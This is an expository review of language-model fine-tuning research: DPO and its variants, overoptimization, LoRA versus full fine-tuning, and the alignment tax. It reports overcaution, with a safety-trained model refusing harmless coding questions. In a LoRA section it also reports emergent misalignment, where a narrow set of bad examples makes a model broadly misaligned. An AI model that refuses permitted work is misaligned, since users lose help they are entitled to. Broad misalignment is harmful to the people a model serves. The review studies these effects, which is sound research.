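Surprisingly, DPO can lower the probability of the preferred reply. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and trace it to the fact that a language model computes all its scores from shared weights. If a model adjusted each reply's score separately, a DPO step on a single pair would raise the preferred reply's score by exactly as much as it lowered the rejected one's, and the preferred reply would always gain probability.

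A model scores each next token by taking the dot product of its internal state and a vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". The difference between the first two is (1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −2, of "No" by 0 and of "Yes" by +3. The step widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it raises the score of "Yes" the most.

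Real models behave like this. Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. In other cases the displacement was harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of it moved to variants such as "yes".

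In one experiment, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a test set of such requests, from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing pairs whose two replies had very similar internal representations was the most effective fix. It worked better than adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for giving the preferred reply. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) is more favourable to the SFT term, reporting that it largely suppressed the decline, but it did not include a comparison run without the term.

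Ren and Sutherland have proposed another mechanism, the squeezing effect, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes. When training lowers the probability of a rejected reply, nearly all other replies also lose probability to the one that was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this pattern in a small model, Pythia-410M, where both the preferred and the rejected replies became less likely as probability gathered on high-confidence outputs. The two explanations are compatible, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several more. That paper also cites studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few replies are correct and displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

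Some decline in the likelihood of preferred replies may be unavoidable. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues points out that in the usual pipeline, the reference model has already learned to imitate those replies. Their average log-ratio is then roughly minus the forward KL, so it must fall whenever the policy moves away from the reference model. In the paper's experiments, quality first rose as the preferred replies became less likely, and dropped only later. An average decline therefore need not be alarming, but this doesn't explain the refusal result, where the problem was which replies became more likely.

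### Overoptimization without a reward model

In RLHF, overoptimization means that the policy's score on a flawed reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would also overoptimize. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method, to train each model to summarise Reddit posts at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

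With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved further from the reference model. Runs with a weak constraint toward the reference model often peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate, so the decline could not be predicted from these training statistics.

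The researchers fitted a curve that earlier work had found for RLHF:

$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $\ln d = a/b - 1$. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL itself, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence supports the hump more firmly than this particular formula.

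Length was one suspected cause of the decline, because people tend to prefer longer summaries and DPO exaggerates that preference. Correcting for length in the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. Weaker models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on length as a cue.

Pipano and colleagues later found the same decline in a newer model, Llama-3-8B. After they trained it with DPO for four passes over the summarisation data, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those it wrote before DPO only 35% of the time. The underlying drift also occurred in a model that handles both images and text. *ACPO* (2026) reports that the implicit reward of the model's preferred replies rose early in DPO and then declined steadily, while that of rejected replies fell to about −25.

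### Dropping or changing the reference

If DPO's reference model is a poor anchor, one response is to remove it. Meng and colleagues' method, SimPO, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and requires the preferred reply to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \ln \pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \ln \pi(y_l) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a reply in tokens. This trains the model on roughly the quantity that determines what it will write, and saves the memory that a second model would take up. Nothing in the loss pulls the policy back, yet Meng and colleagues measured a low KL from the starting model. They credit a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. If so, the training settings are keeping the change small, and different settings might not.

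ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also has no reference model. It adds a preference term to ordinary SFT on the preferred replies and so merges the two stages into one:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\ln p(y_w) - \lambda \ln \sigma\!\left(\ln \frac{p(y_w)}{1 - p(y_w)} - \ln \frac{p(y_l)}{1 - p(y_l)}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the geometric mean of the per-token probabilities, and $\lambda$ weights the preference term. The SFT term anchors training to the preferred replies instead of to a reference model.

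Meng and colleagues compared these methods on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that scores replies against GPT-4 Turbo's. Starting from an SFT version of Mistral-7B, SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, versus 15.1% for DPO and 14.7% for ORPO. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded from 1 to 10, SimPO and DPO tied at 7.3.

Independent comparisons have found less benefit from DPO's variants. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on school mathematics with DPO and 19 variants, five runs each. DPO scored 49.8%, and no variant did significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, and SimPO lowest, at 38.2%. With 7 billion weights the order reversed, and SimPO scored 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*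 (2026) also found no consistent gain over DPO from IPO, ORPO or two other variants on two tasks of writing product reviews.

SimPO's last place is probably weak evidence against the method, because Li ran it with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. With those settings, the preferred reply's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected reply's by 5 nats, a factor of about 150 in probability, just to cancel the margin. At the values of $\beta$ that Meng and colleagues recommend, 2.0 to 2.5, the same margin requires only 0.2 to 0.25 nats. The finding that the choice of loss matters little on this task is more secure, since most of the other variants performed similarly to DPO.

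Other researchers still use a reference model but update it, choose a better one, or use several. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that updating the reference during training reduces overoptimization, and that a stronger or better-matched reference improves results, sometimes beyond those of reference-free methods. Updating the reference has a drawback for anyone who wants a small change, because each update resets the implicit rewards to zero and later training no longer measures distance from the original model. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) builds on a method that takes a weighted average of the DPO losses from several reference models.

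In the worked pair, the reference model strongly favours the rejected reply, so DPO's gradient weakens before the policy ranks the preferred reply above it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* proposes using a reference-free loss for such pairs and ordinary DPO for the rest.

### A heavier penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the problem is the KL penalty, not the reference model. By the odds rule, if rewards span a range $R$, a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ allows a reply's probability to grow by a factor of about $e^{R/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. A reply too rare to appear in the dataset can therefore become the most likely one because of a single error in its estimated reward.

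χPO adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ over the reference model's replies. This penalty grows with the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm, so the policy can multiply a reply's probability by at most about $1 + R/\beta$, or 11 when $R/\beta = 10$. It also bounds how far errors in a reward learned from the reference model's replies can grow when the policy gives different ones. Implementing it changes one line of the DPO loss, replacing $\ln z$ with $z + \ln z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

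An example adapted from Huang and colleagues shows the difference between DPO and χPO. The reference model gives a decent reply, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare replies have probability 0.005 each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. All remaining replies also have reward 0. The dataset contains neither rare reply, so training may easily mistake the worthless one for the excellent one. If it does, the DPO optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the rare worthless reply 60% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.26. The χPO optimum gives that reply 3% of the time and has an average reward of 0.47. DPO also lowers the probability of the decent reply from 50% to 40%, although people preferred it whenever it was compared with a worthless one. Raising $\beta$ would protect DPO from the mistake but also keep it from learning much, and Huang and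 colleagues prove that no value of $\beta$ works well in a more elaborate version of the example.

Two experiments on summarising Reddit posts compare the methods over repeated passes through the data. The figures are percentage win rates, against a fixed baseline for Pythia-1B and against the untrained model for Llama-3-8B. SquaredPO is Pipano and colleagues' own method.

| Passes | DPO, Pythia-1B | χPO, Pythia-1B | DPO, Llama-3-8B | χPO, Llama-3-8B | SquaredPO, Llama-3-8B |
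|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

The Pythia runs used $\beta = 0.05$. When Huang and colleagues cut it to 0.005, DPO's win rate after four passes was 0.5% and χPO's was 51.6%. Part of χPO's advantage comes from using the same $\beta$ for both methods, since χPO's penalty is stronger at any given value and its policies stayed closer to the reference model. After one pass at the standard setting, the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. χPO seems to make training much less likely to go badly wrong, but it doesn't clearly improve on the best result that careful tuning can reach.

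χPO also doesn't fully remove the incentive to lower the probability of rated replies. In Pipano and colleagues' analysis, that incentive depends on the probability ratio $z$ at which the penalty is smallest. This ratio is 0.37 for KL, 0.57 for χPO, and 1 for SquaredPO, which uses the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln z)^2$. In effect, SquaredPO raises $\beta$ for any reply that has lost probability. Preferred replies still became less likely in their runs, but by much less. SquaredPO, χPO and DPO performed nearly equally on general chat benchmarks after one training pass.

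All of these losses still depend only on rated replies. Raheja and Pochhi describe a hybrid that trains on the fixed pairs with DPO and adds, as in RLHF, a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples. The penalty covers replies that nobody rated, but it requires sampling during training, which DPO was meant to avoid.

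## Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how a model's weights can change but doesn't directly constrain its outputs, whereas a KL penalty does the opposite. Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021 to reduce the memory and compute needed for fine-tuning, and it has become the most popular way to adapt a large model without updating all its weights. Researchers have since asked whether this restriction also preserves the model's existing capabilities.

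### How LoRA works

LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$, which has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A, \qquad B \text{ is } d \times r, \quad A \text{ is } r \times k.$$

The developer chooses the rank $r$ and the scaling constant $\alpha$ before training. $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained model. Training then adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which together form an adapter.

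Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. At rank 1, the total is 8,192, or 0.05%. This saves a lot of memory, because training software stores a gradient and several running averages for every number it trains.

In an adapter of rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ is a single column $b$. For an input $x$, the adapter shifts the layer's output by $\alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b$. The shift is always a multiple of $b$, and the input determines which multiple. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $a = (1, 0, -1)$ and $b = (2, 1, 0)$. The input (4, 5, 1) gives $a \cdot x = 3$, so the output shifts by (6, 3, 0). The input (3, 5, 2) shifts it by (2, 1, 0), and the input (2, 7, 2) doesn't shift it at all.

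After training, the developer can merge the adapter by adding $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$, which leaves a single matrix of the original size. The developer can also store $A$ and $B$ separately. One server can then hold one copy of the original model and many adapters, and switching an adapter off restores the original model exactly.

LoRA limits the rank of the change but not its size.

### Learning less and forgetting less

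Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using either continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or SFT on at most about 100 million tokens of questions and answers. They measured learning with short Python problems or grade-school mathematics problems, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. All scores below are percentages.

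| Training | New task, full | New task, LoRA rank 256 | Old abilities, full | Old abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, SFT | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, SFT | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The new-task scores are each method's best, while the scores for old abilities come mostly from the longest runs, so the scores in a row don't always come from the same model. LoRA clearly forgot less when trained on code, but hardly less when trained on mathematics. Lower ranks learned less. After four passes over the code questions, rank 16 scored 35.8%, rank 64 scored 41.7% and rank 256 scored 49.8%.

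Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that any model that changes less will tend to forget less, so they also plotted learning against forgetting over the course of training. In SFT on code, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. In SFT on mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off. On raw mathematical text, the two curves roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning learned more without forgetting more.

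Even LoRA's advantage on code may depend on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Biderman and colleagues tried many learning rates but compared the methods at the rate where each learned the new task best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, point out that full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less. They pretrained small GPT-2 models and fine-tuned them on mathematics, code and general instructions at a range of learning rates, saving checkpoints along the way. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher LoRA ranks also tended to give better trade-offs than lower ones, though one would expect the opposite if a low rank were protecting the model.

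The same held when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mathematics questions that Biderman and colleagues had used. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced the earlier result. The two findings are compatible. LoRA forgets less at the settings people would normally choose, but lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning can give a better trade-off.

Full fine-tuning won only when it used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining. The experiment on the larger model covered only SFT on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly better. LoRA's clearest advantage was on code, which Liu and colleagues tested only on GPT-2.

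Their theory helps explain why rank is a poor guide to forgetting. For a small change $\Delta W$ to one layer, they approximate the damage to pretrained knowledge as proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2,$$

where the average is over the inputs $x$ that the layer receives on pretraining text. Rank does not appear in this expression. The rank-one adapter in the earlier example would do no damage if pretraining inputs all resembled (2, 7, 2), and a lot if they resembled (4, 5, 1). This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL predicts lost abilities better than measures of weight change do.

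### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights differently, even when they perform equally well on the new task. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest pieces of the original matrix. LoRA often added strong new pieces with directions unlike any of the original ones, which they call intruder dimensions.

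In Llama-2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared among the ten strongest pieces at ranks as high as 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics. With the scaling constant $\alpha$ fixed at 8, every rank produced intruder dimensions, and the models forgot more than with $\alpha = 2r$, although they did equally well on the new task.

In RoBERTa, a small language model, the number of intruder dimensions had a correlation of 0.97 with forgetting across learning rates and stages of training. The correlation in Llama-2-7B was weaker, at 0.59. Neither model showed a significant relationship between intruder dimensions and accuracy on the new task. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates it produced many intruder dimensions and forgot more.

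To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers multiplied the singular value of the strongest one in each matrix by a factor $\lambda$ after training, leaving everything else unchanged. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 removed 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, setting $\lambda$ to 0.7 removed 33.2% of the forgetting with no loss of accuracy. Strengthening the intruder dimensions, with $\lambda$ above 1, increased forgetting.

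This is good evidence that part of what LoRA adds is harmful and largely unnecessary for the new task. It is less clear that intruder dimensions do a special kind of harm. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened original pieces of similar strength, and forgetting increased. But this removes something learned in pretraining instead of undoing part of the fine-tuning, as weakening an intruder dimension does. A better control would undo an equally large part of the rest of the update.

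Intruder dimensions can also build up over several rounds of training. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Models trained with LoRA lost earlier abilities much faster than fully fine-tuned models, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each round added a low-rank change, but the sum of many such changes may not be low-rank. They recommend keeping adapters for different tasks separate.

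### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines set out to identify when LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trying many learning rates for each. With SFT on small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning step for step when four conditions held.

- **Layers.** The adapters covered all layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Hu and colleagues had originally adapted only attention layers, which move information between tokens. Adapting only attention layers gave worse results even with the same number of trained numbers.
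- **Capacity.** The adapter was large enough for the information in the dataset. Beyond that point, learning slowed down instead of stopping.
- **Batch size.** The number of examples per training step was not too large. In some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.
- **Learning rate.** It was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

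A rough calculation shows how the capacity condition could explain some of Biderman and colleagues' results. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per trained number, and estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit of information per token. A rank-256 adapter for all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion numbers, so it could store about 1.4 billion bits. That is ample for 103 million tokens of mathematics questions but far too little for 20 billion tokens of code. A rank-16 adapter could store about 88 million bits, barely enough for the 73 million tokens of code questions on which rank 16 fell well short.

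Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. In Thinking Machines' training, a model learns from one score per reply, which provides roughly one bit regardless of the reply's length. In one experiment, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 replies each provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, and training at rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on this task.

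This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning changes weights at nearly full rank, because unrestricted training can use a far higher rank than the task requires. Biderman and colleagues make the same point about their models, in which full fine-tuning produced weight changes with 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank.

The Thinking Machines experiments measured only how well models learned the new task, so they don't settle whether LoRA preserves older abilities.

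### Safety training for reasoning models

Safety training is a promising use for low-rank changes, because refusing harmful requests may be a much simpler behaviour than writing code. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them safer but worse at reasoning. One of their datasets, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with a one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

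In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used this dataset to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. They trained 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Their main LoRA setup used rank 1 on the feed-forward layers only. Another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified the replies to 310 harmful requests, and the safety score was the share classified as safe. They used four benchmarks to test mathematics, science and coding.

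| | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | Low | High |
| Full fine-tuning | High | Clearly reduced |
| LoRA, 7 billion weights | About 0.03 below full fine-tuning | Best checkpoints above the original on every task |
| LoRA, 14 billion weights | Comparable to full fine-tuning | Slightly below the original |

In the 14-billion-weight model, raising the rank made reasoning worse, though only slightly up to rank 8. Safety also fell between ranks 4 and 64. Adapting only the "up" projection, one of three matrices in each feed-forward layer, worked at least as well on the coding tasks as adapting all three. Adapting 16 middle layers was nearly as good as adapting all 48.

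Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the benefit of low rank with a simplified linear model. The old and new tasks use separate input directions, and anything left over from the old task adds error on the new one. Full fine-tuning minimises this error by erasing the old task completely. LoRA can change only $r$ directions, so it has to divide them between learning the new task and erasing the old one.

Suppose the new task needs one direction of strength 3 and the old task uses two, of strengths 2 and 1. The remaining error is the sum of the squared strengths of any new direction not yet learned and any old directions not yet erased. At rank 1, learning the new direction leaves an error of 4 + 1 = 5, while erasing the strongest old direction leaves 9 + 1 = 10, so the best change learns the new task and leaves the old one intact. At rank 2, the best change also erases the stronger old direction,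 and at rank 3 it erases both. This calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which a few passes over a refusal dataset may not do.

The practical result is useful, but the comparison probably overstates LoRA's advantage. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods. If the best rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines found, using the same rate favours LoRA. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that a lower rate would have reduced the damage from full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept $\alpha$ at 16 for every rank. Biderman and colleagues and Shuttleworth and colleagues both got worse results at high ranks when $\alpha$ did not increase with $r$, so the fixed $\alpha$ may partly explain the decline at higher ranks.

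Excessive refusal also accounts for some of the apparent loss of reasoning, since a model that refuses a harmless programming task may still be able to do it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully fine-tuned model often refused to answer coding questions, and that earlier tests had hidden these refusals by supplying the start of the model's reply.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes the loss in reasoning ability to safety examples that differ too much from the model's own writing. Rewriting the examples to resemble the model's outputs raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary SFT on DirectRefusal, while preserving safety. Reasoning degraded more as the data diverged further from the model's outputs. Ten examples were enough to bring out refusals, which suggests that the model could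 already refuse and needed little new learning.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2025) supports that last point. It reports that training for reasoning suppresses a model's earlier safety behaviour without removing it, and that LoRA adapters on a few layers can restore it in four reasoning models without harming their reasoning. So LoRA may work well for refusals largely because the model already has the behaviour. If so, the result would not apply to safety behaviour that a model has to learn from scratch.

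### Broad effects from a rank-one change

A low-rank change can also do a lot of harm. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with a single rank-one adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training the adapter on risky financial advice. The model then answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and the share of coherent but misaligned answers rose sharply.

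The adapter had a low rank but a scaling constant $\alpha$ of 256. At rank 1, this multiplies the product $BA$ by 256, whereas the common rule $\alpha = 2r$ would multiply it by 2.

Rao and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as earlier work suggested. At first, training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse it and make the model resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. These results cast more doubt on how easily the effect can be reversed than on whether a rank-one adapter can cause it.

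A rank-one adapter pushes a layer's output along one line, whatever the subject of the text, which may explain why its effects can be so broad. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found much the same pattern in the vectors that LoRA adapters added to a model's internal state. It compared 20 tokens from a training example with 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and almost all the added vectors pointed along the same line. Adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state, called steering, is an established way to change its behaviour. If the direction an adapter learns affects how the model behaves in general, a narrow dataset can have wide effects.

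Restricting the change to one layer doesn't prevent this either. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduced the effect in a coding model with 32 billion weights by adapting a single layer, though many of the answers with the lowest alignment scores were incoherent.

A tighter limit on rank may even make the problem worse. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained models on insecure code at ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at intermediate ranks, around 50. He suggests that changing the model's general character may be easier for a constrained adapter than learning the narrow skill of writing insecure code. This explanation fits the results only partly, since the lowest ranks are the most constrained, but misalignment didn't simply grow with rank. LoRA also doesn't reliably protect existing refusals. Xue and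 Mirzasoleiman cite several studies in which later fine-tuning weakened them, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

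## Whether staying close preserves capabilities

Training a model to be helpful or safe can make it worse at other things. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, and avoiding it is one of the main reasons to keep a model close to the pretrained model.

### The alignment tax

OpenAI observed an alignment tax in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with SFT and then RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that RLHF lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short scene; and on French-to-English translation.

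InstructGPT's training already included a KL penalty, measured from the SFT model. Raising its coefficient to a hundred times the usual value cut the reward sharply and still did not fully restore SQuAD and DROP. Measuring the KL from GPT-3 instead gave similar results. A pretraining mix worked better. The model kept training on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, which adds a term to the KL-penalised objective $J(\pi)$:

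$$J(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\,[\ln \pi(z)].$$

The mix reduced the performance drops on all of these tests, raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and lowered the reward only slightly. The model still scored below GPT-3 on the other tests.

The KL penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which here were mostly requests from OpenAI's customers. The added term applies to pretraining text, from which the model originally learned to read and translate. Apart from a constant, it equals $-\gamma$ times the forward KL from the distribution of pretraining text to the policy. Both terms keep outputs from drifting, but on different inputs. A very strong penalty on the reinforcement learning prompts did less to preserve capabilities than a moderate one on pretraining text.

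Alignment can still reduce a model's capabilities, by an amount that depends on the method and the ability tested. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, and the resulting models scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across benchmarks, though factual knowledge and instruction following were largely unharmed. Some losses may also not show up on standard benchmarks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested how well models predict people's behaviour, and found that post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the base models improved at this from one generation to the next, but the gap between them and their post-trained versions widened.

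### Forgetting and KL in RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* makes the most detailed case that a small KL protects old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in simulation. They compared SFT with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and had no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, common sense and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

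A method can seem to cause more forgetting just because the model was trained harder, so the researchers trained dozens of models at different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on old ones. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses. Using a larger model did not remove the trade-off, which appeared with SFT on the chemistry questions at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

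To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed far more training runs than was practical with language models, so they built a toy task. They first trained a small network to recognise both clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so the task had many equally good solutions. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic function of each measure ($R^2$).

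| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve. The fit was looser in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates. Neither the rank of the change nor the number of weights changed explained forgetting. Every method produced full-rank changes, and the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning's changes came from the bfloat16 rounding described earlier.

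A correlation alone doesn't show that KL matters more than the choice of algorithm, so Shenfeld and colleagues also ran SFT on labels chosen to keep the KL as small as possible. If the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02, the closest correct solution gives each even label 0.20, at a reverse KL of 0.11 nats. Ordinary SFT might instead train the network to label every even digit "0", which is just as correct but has a reverse KL of 1.71 nats. If each trained network leaves 0.1% of its probability spread over the labels it should avoid, the forward KLs are 0.37 and 5.5 nats. SFT on the closest labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. In this toy setting, then, the results depended on the distribution the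 network learned, regardless of the algorithm used to train it.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

The paper's theorem describes reinforcement learning as two alternating steps. The first step samples replies from the current policy and discards the failures, which leaves the closest distribution to that policy that always succeeds. The second step trains the policy to match this distribution as closely as the network can. Repeating these steps leads to the successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model.

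The theorem requires a 0-or-1 reward, a finite set of replies, and a network whose possible policies form an exponential family, a class of distributions with convenient geometry. The network must also be able to represent a policy that always succeeds, and the errors in the second step must add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't generally form an exponential family. The theorem also assumes that every policy gives every reply some probability. Taken literally, this conflicts with requiring a policy that always succeeds, because a policy that gives every reply some probability can approach perfect success but never reach it.

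Ordinary gradient steps can miss the closest solution even when a model has only three possible replies. In one such model, replies A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only B and C succeed. If training adjusts one score per reply by plain gradient ascent, B's score rises faster than C's because the model samples B more often. By the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time, it gives B about 82% of the time and C about 17%. The closest policy with that success rate gives B 59% of the time and C 40%. The trained policy's reverse KL from the original model is 0.76 nats, compared with 0.64 for the closest policy. So the theorem is best read as explaining why training tends toward nearby solutions.

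Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on-policy, on replies that the current model has just sampled, and lowers the probability of failed replies. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry questions, and training on the model's own samples was the important one. An algorithm that sampled from the model but trained only on correct replies caused as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which lowered the probability of wrong answers taken from another model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

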